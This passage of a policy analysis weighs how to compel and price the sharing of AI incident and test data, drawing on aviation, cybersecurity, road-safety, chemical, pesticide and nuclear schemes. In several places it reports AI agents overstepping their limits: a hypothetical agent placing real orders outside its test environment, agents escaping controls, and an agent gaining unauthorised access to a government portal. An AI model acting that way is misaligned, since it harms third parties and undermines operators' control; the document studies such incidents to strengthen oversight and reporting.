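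Free riding explains why AIS had so many readers and so few contributors, but it doesn't fully explain why the readers left. The feed was free, so they had no reason to leave unless it wasn't worth processing. Weak contributions may have made it so, but CISA also ran the programme with very few people. In 2017 and 2018 AIS had no dedicated staff, and by 2018 its manager was spending a fifth of her time on it. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the inspector general later found a lack of outreach was holding the service back.

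The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, objected that the inspector general had measured the volume of indicators, not whether they stopped any attacks, and had treated AIS as CISA's only channel when it was one of several. For the 2025 review, the inspector general asked 135 private participants about AIS, and ten responded. Those ten found it useful, but they may well have been the most satisfied.

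AIS also shows that an unenforced instruction can achieve little. A White House memorandum in 2016 told federal agencies to take part, yet the number connected fell from 52 in 2020 to 18 in 2024. Some agencies could get the data indirectly through other services, so the fall may overstate how many lost interest.

### The aviation data pool

The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) is also voluntary and free, but organisations that join must be willing to share data with an independent steward. The reference article *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)* describes the steward, MITRE, as a non-profit research organisation that acts as a trusted intermediary between the airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration.

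In return, member airlines have been able since 2010 to compare their own safety performance with a de-identified industry average, according to ASIAS's *About* page. An airline can check, for instance, whether its crews get more warnings about flying too close to the ground than crews at other airlines do, which it could not work out from its own records.

Members also get the results of joint studies. An industry-government safety team adopted three safety measures based on an early analysis of those ground-proximity warnings. ASIAS now reports more than 150 studies and 24 such measures, all of which airlines adopted voluntarily.

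ASIAS had 7 members in 2007, 42 in 2012 and more than 275 in 2025. The recent growth has come from outside the airlines. The Flight Safety Foundation counted 45 airlines and 15 business operators in 2015. NBAA (2019), the business-aviation association, listed 47 airlines and 88 business operators. ASIAS now lists 45 commercial carriers and 161 general-aviation and on-demand operators. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that membership involved minimal cost and tight security, and that recruiters attributed the business operators' willingness to join to earlier groundwork on pooling flight data.

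These figures show that companies will contribute to a pool year after year without a law requiring it. They don't show how many accidents ASIAS has prevented. The fatal accident rate in US commercial aviation had already fallen by 83% by 2007, when ASIAS began. The figures also don't identify the airlines that stayed out or how many incidents those airlines have, so they can't show whether the company with the most to report joins.

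AIS and ASIAS are both free, so price does not explain why one struggled to find contributors and the other did not. The reciprocal rule and the benchmark, which gives each member something to use at once, are both plausible reasons. But the schemes differ in many other ways. For example, airlines already record flight data in similar formats, whereas cyber-threat indicators come from all kinds of organisations and go stale quickly. Two cases are too few to tell which of these differences mattered.

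Like airlines, AI developers are few and already keep logs. They don't yet have a common format for the logs or an intermediary with MITRE's standing.

### Counting how often things go wrong

Members of a voluntary pool can learn how accidents happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many went unreported. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that if a database built on press or volunteer reports shows more incidents this year, the technology may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or journalists may be paying more attention.

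Abraham and colleagues found an exception in self-driving cars. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report collisions, and it also records the miles the cars drive, so a collision rate can be calculated. They compared these reports with 75 press-reported incidents in the AI Incident Database between 2014 and early 2025. The press reports arrived 170 days late on average, and 57% of the months had no incidents. They concluded that statistical models could not make up for such gaps without expert judgement.

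*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found a similar pattern in American healthcare, where voluntary reporting left out incidents and produced records that researchers could not compare. A duty to share would help with both problems if it set a common format. For AI agents, it would also need a measure of use, such as hours of operation, equivalent to miles driven for cars.

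### Objections to compulsion

In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says that sweeping requirements would be cumbersome for companies and lead to unnecessary data collection. He adds that such mandates sometimes don't produce "information that's all that useful".

In the worked example, a report that costs $2m is worth compelling only if it saves each of the nine other companies more than about $220,000. Below that, Thierer would be right, because the duty would waste money. A reciprocal pool would then be better because companies could decline to join it. However, AIS suggests that voluntary schemes can also fill up with information that few people can use. Thierer himself proposes concentrating on critical incidents involving specific capabilities, so he objects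 mainly to a broad duty.

Thierer also expects reporting to invite litigation. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, thinks the risk of litigation is why companies have been so reluctant to share. He founded the AI Incident Database and had hoped companies would contribute to it. Like Hoefer, he notes that incident records would help plaintiffs, and he adds that courts have begun to apply product liability to software. In March 2026, for example, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction.

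Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that has proposed a national incident database, replies that reporting reduces the risk, because a company that took part in industry-wide monitoring and acted on what it learned can show a court that it behaved reasonably. This is true for a company that acted, but the same records would count against one that received a warning and ignored it.

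A better reply is that a company's legal risk overstates what a report costs society. Suppose half of the $2m in the example is damages the developer expects to pay because of the report. The developer counts this as a cost, but most of the money would go to people harmed by the incident. Fear of lawsuits may explain why Larch stays silent, but it does not show that Larch's report would cost more than it is worth. That fear does mean a duty without legal protection would meet strong resistance, and Thierer thinks such a policy is unlikely to succeed.

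Some companies fear that compulsory sharing would expose their trade secrets. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, would require large developers to report accidents and submit to audits. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, says in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) that the bill's auditing and data-sharing requirements could put "entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records" at risk. The draft's mandates are aimed at developers with more than $500m in revenue, so few entrepreneurs would be affected. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action answers that going without the outside auditors would be riskier. That may be right, but it doesn't address trade secrets, which need a well-written exception.

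The last objection is that a duty backed by fines could damage the trust that reporting depends on. McGregor believes people in aviation report failures because they know the system exists to prevent the next one, not to punish anyone, and that AI needs the same blameless culture. The Frontier Model Forum's warning that companies would say less in sharing forums is a version of this objection.

But McGregor also gives a reason for governments to collect the data. He told Bloomberg Government that without good official statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one causes. Customers trust aviation, he argues, because the government counts accidents and knows how safe each mile is. Aviation has both compulsory accident records and confidential voluntary reports, so the two can coexist. Evidence is still needed to determine whether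 a new duty reduces voluntary reporting.

### Compulsory for severe events, voluntary for near misses

Jeanmarie proposes using severity to decide which reports are compulsory and which are voluntary. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. They could choose whether to report near misses and operational failures. Dixon and Frase also recommend combining compulsory and voluntary reporting, and they add a channel for the public. This could help enforce the duty to report, because someone like Larch's supplier could tell the shared body about an incident that the company had left out.

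Suppose, in the worked example, that only one of the frequent reporter's three incidents is severe, that all of the other developers' incidents are severe, and that everyone under the duty can read the reports. The frequent reporter now pays $2m and saves $4.5m, so it gains from the arrangement instead of losing. The ten developers together are $25m better off, compared with $18m if it had left a reciprocal pool and $30m if it had reported everything. The $5m shortfall from full reporting is the value of its two near misses, which it does not report.

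If companies must share severe events but can choose whether to share near misses, free riding is likely to be worst for near misses. Outsiders often learn of a severe event anyway, but usually only the company knows about a near miss. Reciprocal access could help by requiring developers to contribute their own near misses if they want to read other companies'.

The choice of which incidents must be reported also matters. As described, Jeanmarie's list would probably leave reporting of the Hugging Face breach voluntary, since it killed nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and involved no such materials. The state laws have much the same gap. McGregor suggests that governments start with security incidents, because they have long experience of collecting security data and the politics are easier. That would probably cover the breach, but it might leave out Larch's orders, which involved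 no break-in. To cover both, a designer could require a report whenever a model gets past its developer's controls, regardless of the harm that follows, and leave other near misses to the voluntary channel.

### Questions to answer before choosing compulsion

1. *Is a typical report worth more to other companies and the public than it costs to write?* If not, narrow the duty or cut the cost of reporting before compelling anyone.
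2. *Can the shared body keep non-contributors out, and would that be safe?* A benchmark is easy to withhold. A warning that agents are escaping their test environments should probably go to everyone, which removes one of the main reasons to contribute.
3. *Who has the most to report, and would they join voluntarily?* If a few companies have most of the incidents, a pool of willing members may miss most of the evidence.
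4. *Could anyone discover an incident that a company did not report?* Without audits, whistleblowers or complaints from outsiders, a duty applies mainly to honest companies.
5. *Does the scheme need to know how often incidents happen, or only how?* Reliable rates need near-complete reporting and a measure of use. Lessons about causes can come from a partial sample.
6. *How much of the company's reluctance is fear of lawsuits?* If it is most of it, legal protection might bring in the reports without a duty, and a duty without protection might bring in very thin ones.
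7. *Has anyone run a voluntary scheme properly?* A scheme with no dedicated staff and nothing useful to give back may fail for reasons that compulsion would not fix.

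## Setting the price: free, at cost or with compensation

A company that has to share its data could receive nothing, the cost of handing the data over, part of the cost of producing it, or other companies' data in return. For some records, this choice only affects who pays a small bill, but for others it determines whether anyone produces the data.

### A $6m test set and a $40,000 log

Suppose Larch is considering building a set of tests for agents that shop online. The mock shops, the tasks and the people who check the results would cost $6m. The tests would be worth $3m to Larch, which could fix faults before its customers ran into them, and $3m to each of two other developers that sell similar agents. Their total value to the three companies would be $9m, which is more than they cost.

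Larch won't build the tests on its own, because it would spend $6m to gain $3m. It needs the other two companies to contribute. If a law obliges Larch to give the finished tests away, the others have no reason to contribute, so Larch doesn't build them. If all three companies split the cost equally, each pays $2m for tests worth $3m to it, so the tests get built.

The log of Larch's stray orders is different because Larch already has it. To share it, Larch would spend about $40,000 of staff time extracting the relevant lines, explaining them and removing trade secrets. If nobody pays Larch, it loses that money, but the log still exists. Sharing the log is worthwhile as long as it is worth more than $20,000 to each of the other two companies.

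The $40,000 covers only preparation, not the legal risk that could make up part of the $2m cost of a report in the earlier example. A price is a poor remedy for that risk because Larch's competitors would end up paying for its lawsuits.

The four pricing rules have these effects on the two records:

| Rule | What the supplier receives | The $6m test set | The incident log |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | Nothing | Nobody builds it | Larch shares it and bears the $40,000 |
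| Hand-over cost | The cost of preparing and sending the data | Nobody builds it, because Larch would still bear the $6m | Larch shares it and the others repay the $40,000 |
| Share of production cost | Part of what the data cost to produce | Larch builds it and each company pays $2m | Larch shares it, but the companies must agree how much of its logging system to charge for |
| Free exchange among contributors | Access to the other contributors' data | Larch builds it if the others build something comparable | Larch shares it if the others have logs to exchange |

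Free exchange can make expensive tests worth building even if the companies don't pay each other. If each of the three companies spends $6m building a different test set, and each set is worth $3m to every company, then each company can use tests worth $9m to it. But this works only if all three can build good tests, and someone would have to judge the quality of each set.

Sharing the production cost can also exclude developers that would benefit from the data. Suppose the tests would be worth $1m to a fourth, smaller developer. An equal share among four is $1.5m, so the small developer would go without, although giving it a copy would cost almost nothing. If it paid $0.8m, all four would be better off, because the other three would pay about $1.73m each instead of $2m. But whoever sets that price has to know what the tests are worth to the small developer, which has an incentive to understate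 their value.

### Emergency requests under the Data Act

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets public bodies demand data from companies in cases of exceptional need. It uses two of the pricing rules.

Large and medium-sized companies must provide data needed to respond to a public emergency, and must do so free of charge. Micro and small enterprises must also provide the data but can claim compensation. The EU defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10m in turnover or assets. Few frontier developers would qualify for compensation, though the supplier that received Larch's stray orders might.

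Outside emergency response, the public body may ask only for non-personal data that it needs for a specific task laid down in law, and only after it has tried every other way to get it, including offering to buy it at market rates. It can't request data from micro or small enterprises. The company can charge for the technical and organisational costs of complying, including anonymisation, plus a reasonable margin. It can't charge when the data is for official statistics and national law forbids buying it.

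Compensation for a non-emergency request is therefore the hand-over cost plus a small amount. It would cover the $40,000 for Larch's log but only a small part of a $6m test set.

The free emergency rule rests partly on the idea that emergencies are rare, so most companies will seldom bear the cost. That reasoning would be weak for a shared body that collects reports all year. At $40,000 a report, a developer with 50 reportable events a year would spend $2m on preparation. Under the Act, a major cybersecurity incident can count as a public emergency, but only if the authorities have formally determined or declared an emergency and the incident risks serious and lasting harm. Larch's thirty orders would fall far short of these conditions.

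The non-emergency route may soon disappear. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, would replace the article that defines exceptional need with one limited to public emergencies, according to Data Stewards' *Is this the end of Business-to-Government (B2G) sharing?*. Small companies could still ask for compensation. The European Commission justifies the change on its *digital package* page by saying that governments should have enough data for a flood or a pandemic, without extra burdens on companies at other times. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the change could make the mechanism useless for public-interest purposes outside a crisis while still allowing a broad reading of "emergency".

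EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes a Council text that keeps the narrower regime, with requests tied almost exclusively to emergencies. The change was not yet law. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* explains that negotiations with the European Parliament were to begin once Parliament had agreed its own position. If the change passes, a public body that wants routine incident data from AI developers will need a different legal basis, even if it is willing to pay.

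### Road-safety data and the words "where possible"

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 886/2013* (2013) also imposes a standing duty to share safety data in the EU. It covers eight kinds of danger on main roads, including slippery surfaces, wrong-way drivers, obstacles and unprotected accident sites. Road operators and traffic-information companies must detect these dangers, collect the data and make it available through a national access point (a website or register run by each member state). The data must be in a standard machine-readable format and available to users without discrimination.

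The regulation's full title refers to providing this information "where possible, free of charge to users", and the regulation defines "free of charge" as "at no extra cost for the end users at the point of use". The end users are drivers, so the phrase doesn't require companies to give one another data for free. A driver may still have to pay for a phone contract, a radio licence or the equipment that receives the warnings. The words "where possible" weaken the requirement further, and the regulation doesn't explain when free provision would be impossible.

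The regulation sets no price for exchanges between companies and refers instead to the access rules in an older directive on the reuse of public-sector information. That directive is a poor guide to what a carmaker may charge a navigation company.

The results after more than ten years are mixed. In the European Commission's *Analysis of the Member States' 2025 ITS reports* (2026), which covers intelligent transport systems, 17 member states reported that a warning service covered more than 90% of the relevant roads. Three reported less than 30%, and seven reported no coverage. The Commission also found that the access points still lacked data from private companies.

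The Commission links the shortage of data to weak enforcement, since member states reported few compliance checks, and suggests that the regulation is unclear about vehicle data and about who has which duties. It was revising the rules, and the European Commission's *Implementation of Directive 2010/40/EU* (2026) gave the third quarter of 2026 as the expected adoption date. It would be a mistake to blame the shortage on the unclear price, because a duty can fail to produce data for reasons unrelated to payment. Even so, a designer who wants companies to exchange data for free should at least put that in writing.

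Unlike some related regulations, this one makes operators collect data as well as share them. A Council of the European Union document describes another traffic-data regulation, in force from 2017, that applied only to data already in digital, machine-readable form and did not require anyone to share them free of charge. To detect a slippery road, an operator may have to buy cameras and weather stations. Many operators are public bodies, so taxpayers or toll-payers cover the cost. An AI developer ordered to collect new data and give them away would have to pay for the collection itself.

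### Free exchange in Data for Road Safety

Carmakers, traffic-information companies and public authorities have agreed on a price, which the regulation leaves open. Their scheme, Data for Road Safety, began as a task force in 2017, ran a trial from 2019, and moved to a multi-party agreement in October 2020. ERTICO's *Data for Road Safety* page lists 21 partners.

*ERTICO-ITS Europe activities relevant to Mobility Data Infrastructure* (Csepinszky, 2025) sets out the agreement's three main principles. Partners don't pay each other for data, anyone who receives something must give something in return, and partners may use the data only to create road-safety information.

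Partners don't all have to contribute the same thing. Suppose several cars skid on the same bend. The carmaker supplies the sensor data, a second company cleans them and combines them with data from other makes, a third works out that the road is icy, and a fourth sends the warning to drivers. Autovista24's *Deploying data to improve road safety* (2020) describes this arrangement as safety data in return for services. In a similar AI scheme, a company with few incidents could earn access by analysing other companies' logs or building a filter they could all use, instead of supplying one report for every report it received.

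The use limit helps explain why the carmakers can accept sharing safety data for free. In-vehicle data also have commercial uses, such as in insurance and repairs, and the partners treat any use other than safety information as commercial. A carmaker can therefore share a skid warning for free and still sell data about how its customers drive. Larch would similarly worry if a competitor could use its logs to build a better shopping agent.

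The scheme shows that competitors can exchange safety data for free under contract, but not that the arrangement can support itself indefinitely. Csepinszky, a senior manager at ERTICO, concludes that the sector still has to find a business model to sustain the exchange. The partners also have a legal duty that joining doesn't change, so the scheme doesn't show what companies would do without the law.

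### Sharing the cost of chemical tests

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, applies the rule that saved Larch's test set. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit safety data, which may require expensive laboratory studies. Other companies selling the same substance need the same data.

A newcomer has to ask the agency whether anyone has registered the substance. If the existing data include tests on vertebrate animals, the newcomer must ask for them and may not repeat the tests. It can choose whether to ask for other studies. The newcomer and the earlier registrants must then make every effort to agree on a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way to share the cost. If they can't agree, the agency can let the newcomer rely on the data once it has paid a share, and an owner that has handed over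 the full study report can claim an equal share of the cost in a national court. A newcomer pays only for the data that its own registration needs. The data requirements grow with the quantity sold, so small producers usually have less to pay for.

Suppose three companies have split a $6m set of studies and a fourth joins in year five. Under an equal split, it pays $1.5m and each of the first three gets $0.5m back. An implementing regulation from 2016 generally requires cost-sharing agreements to provide for such refunds. Without refunds, companies would save money by joining late.

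Under REACH, the right to payment expires twelve years after a company submits a study summary as part of a registration. Any other manufacturer or importer can then use the summary to register the substance without paying. The first large batch of registrations was due by the end of November 2010, so many of those summaries became free in 2022. A newcomer could save money by waiting, but it couldn't sell more than a tonne a year in the meantime.

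Twelve years would be far too long for AI tests, because a test set can lose its value within a year or two as models improve or its questions leak into training data. With a payment period of one or two years, the maker would receive most of what the tests will ever earn, and everyone could then use them for free while they are still somewhat useful.

### Pesticide data and arbitration

The US pesticide law, FIFRA, also makes later users pay, but it leaves the amount to negotiation and, if that fails, to an arbitrator. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) won't register a pesticide without data on its safety. For a new active ingredient, the company that produced the data generally has ten years in which nobody else may rely on them without its permission. After those ten years, and for other data from the start, a competitor can rely on the data without permission if it offers to pay.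 The obligation to pay ends fifteen years after the original company submitted the data.

The process is designed so that an argument over money doesn't keep a product off the market:

1. The competitor sends the original company an offer to pay and gives the EPA proof of it.
2. The EPA can register the competitor's product before the two have agreed on an amount.
3. If they haven't agreed within 90 days, either can start binding arbitration.
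4. The arbitrator sets the amount. A court can overturn the decision only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct.
5. A competitor that refuses to take part or to pay can lose its registration. An original company that refuses to take part loses its right to compensation.

The statute doesn't specify how arbitrators should calculate the amount, and there are two quite different ways to do it. One is to divide the cost of the tests, which would give Larch $2m from each of its two competitors. The other is to base the payment on what the data are worth to the competitor, which could give Larch up to $3m from each, enough to recover the whole $6m cost of the tests. In an early dispute between the chemical companies Stauffer and PPG, the arbitrators combined the two and awarded Stauffer half of its direct testing costs plus a royalty on PPG's sales.

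A higher award gives companies more reason to test, but makes it harder for competitors to enter the market. The uncertainty has a cost of its own, because a competitor has to make its offer without knowing what it will end up paying. (The Supreme Court case about this law, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, concerns when the government's use of such data takes a company's property, which matters for the legal basis of a duty.)

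Both chemical laws depend on companies needing safety data to sell their products, which frontier AI developers mostly don't. A pesticide maker without data must either pay for the existing studies or run its own. The American state laws on frontier AI don't prescribe which tests to run, so a developer that didn't want to pay for Larch's tests could go without them. Data compensation would bring in much more money if regulators required a particular test or accepted a shared one as proof that a developer had assessed a risk properly.

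### By-product data that are not quite free

The two Larch examples suggest requiring free hand-over of by-product data and paying for purpose-made data. European law already makes a similar distinction for cars. Under the Data Act, owners of connected cars, and companies they choose, can access raw data and data that the manufacturer has processed just enough to make usable. The European Commission's *Guidance on vehicle data* (2025) includes wheel speed, fault codes and average fuel consumption in this accessible data. The manufacturer can keep information that results from further investment in analysis, such as an assessment of how severe a crash was.

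But the same guidance confirms that a manufacturer that must give data to another business can charge reasonable compensation, even for raw data. The amount can include a margin and reflect investment in collecting the data, although small companies and non-profit research organisations pay no more than the cost of making the data available. The recipient in these cases may be an insurer or a repair chain that will make money from the data. A duty to share safety data for free is easier to defend if recipients are not allowed to use the data that way.

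By-product data also cost something to collect and keep. De Michiel, Iskandar and colleagues (2024) point out in *A study on the market for in-vehicle data in the EU* that cars use many data points immediately and never store them, and that sending data out of the car adds to the manufacturer's costs. Manufacturers therefore usually collect only what they need for their own services or their customers. The European carmakers' association paid for the study and had an interest in that conclusion, but the point is plausible and applies to AI agents too. If a developer kept its logs for only a week, or recorded an agent's commands but not the pages it saw, a duty to share "existing" logs would yield very little. Rule designers who want useful logs at no charge should specify what companies must record and how long they must keep it, even though this makes the data slightly less of a by-product.

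### Three hard cases

**Costly investigations.** Larch's log shows that its agent ordered supplies from the real website, but it may not show why. To find out, engineers might have to rebuild the test environment and run the agent hundreds of times, which could cost $1m. Other developers would probably learn more from the explanation than from the log, which Larch produces anyway. If Larch had to give both away, it might stop investigating as soon as it had fixed its own problem.

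This danger is smaller than it looks if Larch needs the explanation anyway. A company that doesn't know why its agent left the test environment can't be confident that the agent won't do it again. If the investigation costs $1m and saves Larch $3m, Larch will do it even if everyone else gets the results for free. Larch would also have produced the test set under a duty to share it for free if the set had been worth $7m to Larch alone. The important question is whether a company would still produce the data if it had to give them away, which depends on both their value to the company and their cost.

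A workable compromise is to require Larch to share, free of charge, the log and the facts it has already established, and to have the shared body pay for any further investigation it wants. American aviation handles accidents similarly. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, investigates at public expense and publishes its findings, while the airlines and manufacturers involved provide technical help.

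If a government has paid for a test, charging other developers for the results would let one company profit from public money. The test doesn't depend on that income, so the results should be free, apart from anything that would help an attacker. If the funding is mixed, companies can divide only the privately funded share. For example, if a government paid $4m of Larch's $6m, the three companies would split the remaining $2m, at about $670,000 each.

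REACH and FIFRA require compensation for safety data even when the law already requires the tests. The simple rule would make these data free, because a company can't avoid sharing them by skipping a test it must run to sell its product. But there is a good reason for compensation. If the first company paid for all the studies and its competitors used them for free, it would have higher costs for the same product. Each company would want another to go first, and a substance with modest sales might never reach the market.

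For AI, this argument applies only to some tests. A toxicity study of a pesticide applies to any company's batch of it, so a competitor that can use the study doesn't have to pay for its own. Test results for Larch's model describe only that model, so a competitor can learn from them which dangers to look for but still has to test its own model. The competitor saves much more if it gets the test itself, including the tasks, mock websites and scoring. A scheme could therefore require developers to share the results of mandatory tests for free and to share reusable tests in return for part of their cost. Having to share results for free could still discourage testing if companies fear what the results would reveal, and payment from competitors would not remove that fear.

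### Free access for outside evaluators

Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) agree to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to their models after release. This includes the most capable version on the market and, where they exist, its written chains of reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can provide access through their normal programming interface, on their own premises or in other ways. The code exempts models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, one already shown to carry acceptable risk.

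The developer pays for this access, which takes expensive computing power and staff to choose the evaluators, set up secure access and answer questions. Free access doesn't cover the evaluators' salaries, however. If an evaluation uses $200,000 of computing time and $500,000 of researchers' time, the developer pays the first sum, and the evaluators have to find the second from a government, a foundation or their own budget. Free access will therefore produce few tests if nobody funds the evaluators.

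For evaluations before release, by contrast, the code commits developers to having qualified outside evaluators test a model's systemic risks. There are again exceptions, including one for developers that search early enough and can't find anyone suitable. The developer appoints the evaluators and would normally pay them. Payment gets the tests done, but a company that depends on Larch for its next contract may not want to give Larch bad news.

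Developers benefit from giving free access because they can learn from the evaluators' findings. Under the code, they may use these findings only to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, and they agree not to train models on the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission. Without these limits, an evaluator could give away a test set worth millions by running it on Larch's model. Developers also agree not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service.

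### Paying for the shared body

Taxpayers often pay the people who check reports, remove identifying details and send out warnings. The US aviation regulator funds the confidential reporting system that NASA runs. In Europe, member states manage the access points for road data, and the EU helps pay to connect them. The Commission's 2026 analysis describes a technical-assistance project for 2025 to 2027 that involves every member state, and another, running until 2028, to improve the access points in 13 of them. Public money keeps the shared body independent of the companies and lets it warn everyone. But public funding is easy to cut, and a series of projects that each last a few years is a weak basis for a permanent service. The cybersecurity feed that ran for two years without dedicated staff shows the risk of adding a free service to an agency's existing work.

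Members can fund the body through dues, as companies do in many industry associations. This is quick to set up because it needs no legislation. But the largest members usually pay the most, and a body that gets a third of its income from one developer may hesitate to send out a warning that embarrasses that developer.

Charging readers for access would make the most of what the body produces, but it would shut out the small developers and outside researchers who can least afford to pay. Charging companies for each report they submitted would be worse, because the company that looked hardest for problems would pay the most. Paying companies more for a report than it cost them to prepare would let them profit from sending in trivial ones.

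A levy on developers avoids most of these problems if it depends on their size and not on how many reports they send or read. Chemical companies already pay fees to the European Chemicals Agency when they register substances, and larger companies pay more than small ones. Suppose the shared body for AI cost $5m a year and ten large developers split the bill equally. Each would pay $500,000, which is 0.1% of revenue for a company at California's $500m threshold and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. But a levy needs a law, and the government would have to pass the money on to the shared body without using the budget to influence which warnings it sends.

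## Choosing the legal basis for the duty

A duty to hand over safety data needs a legal basis to be binding. A legislature can write it into a statute, or a regulator can attach it to a licence. Companies can accept it by contract when they join an industry-wide body. An insurer or a large customer can require it before signing a contract.

| Instrument | Whom it reaches | Enforcement | Escape routes |
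|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Every company that fits the legal definition and does business in the jurisdiction | Fines and court orders | Stay below the threshold, read the trigger narrowly, move the work abroad, or challenge the law |
| Licence condition | Companies that need the licence | Suspension or loss of the licence, besides fines | Do the work in a place or form that needs no licence |
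| Membership contract | Companies that join | Peer pressure and expulsion, rarely a lawsuit | Don't join, or leave |
| Insurer's or customer's condition | Companies that need that insurance or that customer | Higher premiums, refused claims, cancelled contracts | Self-insure, or sell to someone else |

A duty written into a licence is probably the hardest to ignore. A British nuclear site licence has 36 standard conditions, and the seventh requires the operator to notify, record, investigate and report incidents. An operator that refuses could lose the right to run its reactor. But developers in the United States and the EU don't need a licence to train or release a frontier model. A legislature would have to create a licensing requirement first, which is a much bigger decision than imposing a reporting duty.

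Customers can require incident reporting by contract, without new legislation. The US Department of Defense requires contractors that handle certain sensitive data to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. AI contracts seem less developed. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a NIST workshop in May 2026 identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification. But customers mainly want to hear about incidents that affect them, so the contract has to name the shared body as a recipient for other developers to learn from the reports.

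### INPO and WANO

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Members fund it, report equipment failures and other events to it, and let its teams inspect their plants. INPO shares the lessons with the other members. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, does similar work internationally.

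Neither body can fine anyone. INPO relies heavily on chief executives not wanting to look bad in front of one another. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes an executive at the power company NRG Energy, who says chief executives are "really challenged by their peers" about their results and plans to improve. Another executive says that when INPO's head calls, you call back immediately.

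This peer pressure can force people out of their jobs. The federal regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the utility's management, and its top executives soon left. But the shutdown came first, so their departure should not be attributed to peer pressure alone.

Operators also have financial reasons to care about one another's safety, because one operator's carelessness can cost the others money. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the first layer of insurance, every US reactor operator has to contribute up to roughly $160m per reactor. Operators also own some of their insurers. The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* describes mutual insurers that the industry set up, such as Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited.

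Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, thinks it would be nearly impossible to insure an American plant that didn't belong to INPO. US law requires reactor operators to carry insurance, so if he is right, INPO membership is in effect mandatory, even though it is formally voluntary. British operators must also have insurance or other financial security to cover their liabilities, according to INDECS (2011). A legislature could create a similar arrangement for AI by requiring developers to carry liability insurance and leaving insurers to insist that they join a shared body.

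Members benefit from INPO too. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. The article puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10m.

Newcomers may not share this view. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but several nuclear startups are reluctant to join, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. AI has many more newcomers than nuclear power, and its developers don't insure one another. A serious accident at one developer could bring strict regulation for all of them, which gives them some common interest, but Larch wouldn't have to pay for a rival's accident.

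### The draft Shared AI Findings Exchange

SAFE would be a membership scheme without the backing of insurers. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which proposed it, launched on 27 July 2026 with about two dozen members and had more than 120 a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting.

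According to Axios, members would have to report when an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses and preserve the evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's actions, and the permissions and credentials it had.

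None of these triggers requires an injury, so SAFE would clearly cover the Hugging Face breach. It is less certain whether SAFE would cover Larch's stray orders, because the supplier's website is open to any customer but the supplier never agreed to receive test orders from an agent. Larch couldn't avoid reporting by explaining that it meant the agent to use a mock site, because under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable."

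Members would have these deadlines, which Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible data exposure |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Provides an update on repairs |

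The 30-day deadline is weaker than it looks because it is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a cautious lawyer could nearly always find a constraint that applies. The confidential report is therefore the more dependable part of the scheme.

Companies are currently much slower. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the security company Manifold Security counted 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents did harm their operators hadn't intended. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

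A deadline can shorten only part of that delay. One of OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health-statistics portal in June 2026. OpenAI identified the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. Under a four-day deadline that started when OpenAI identified the breach, the government would have heard sooner, but the weeks before anyone noticed the breach would have been no shorter.

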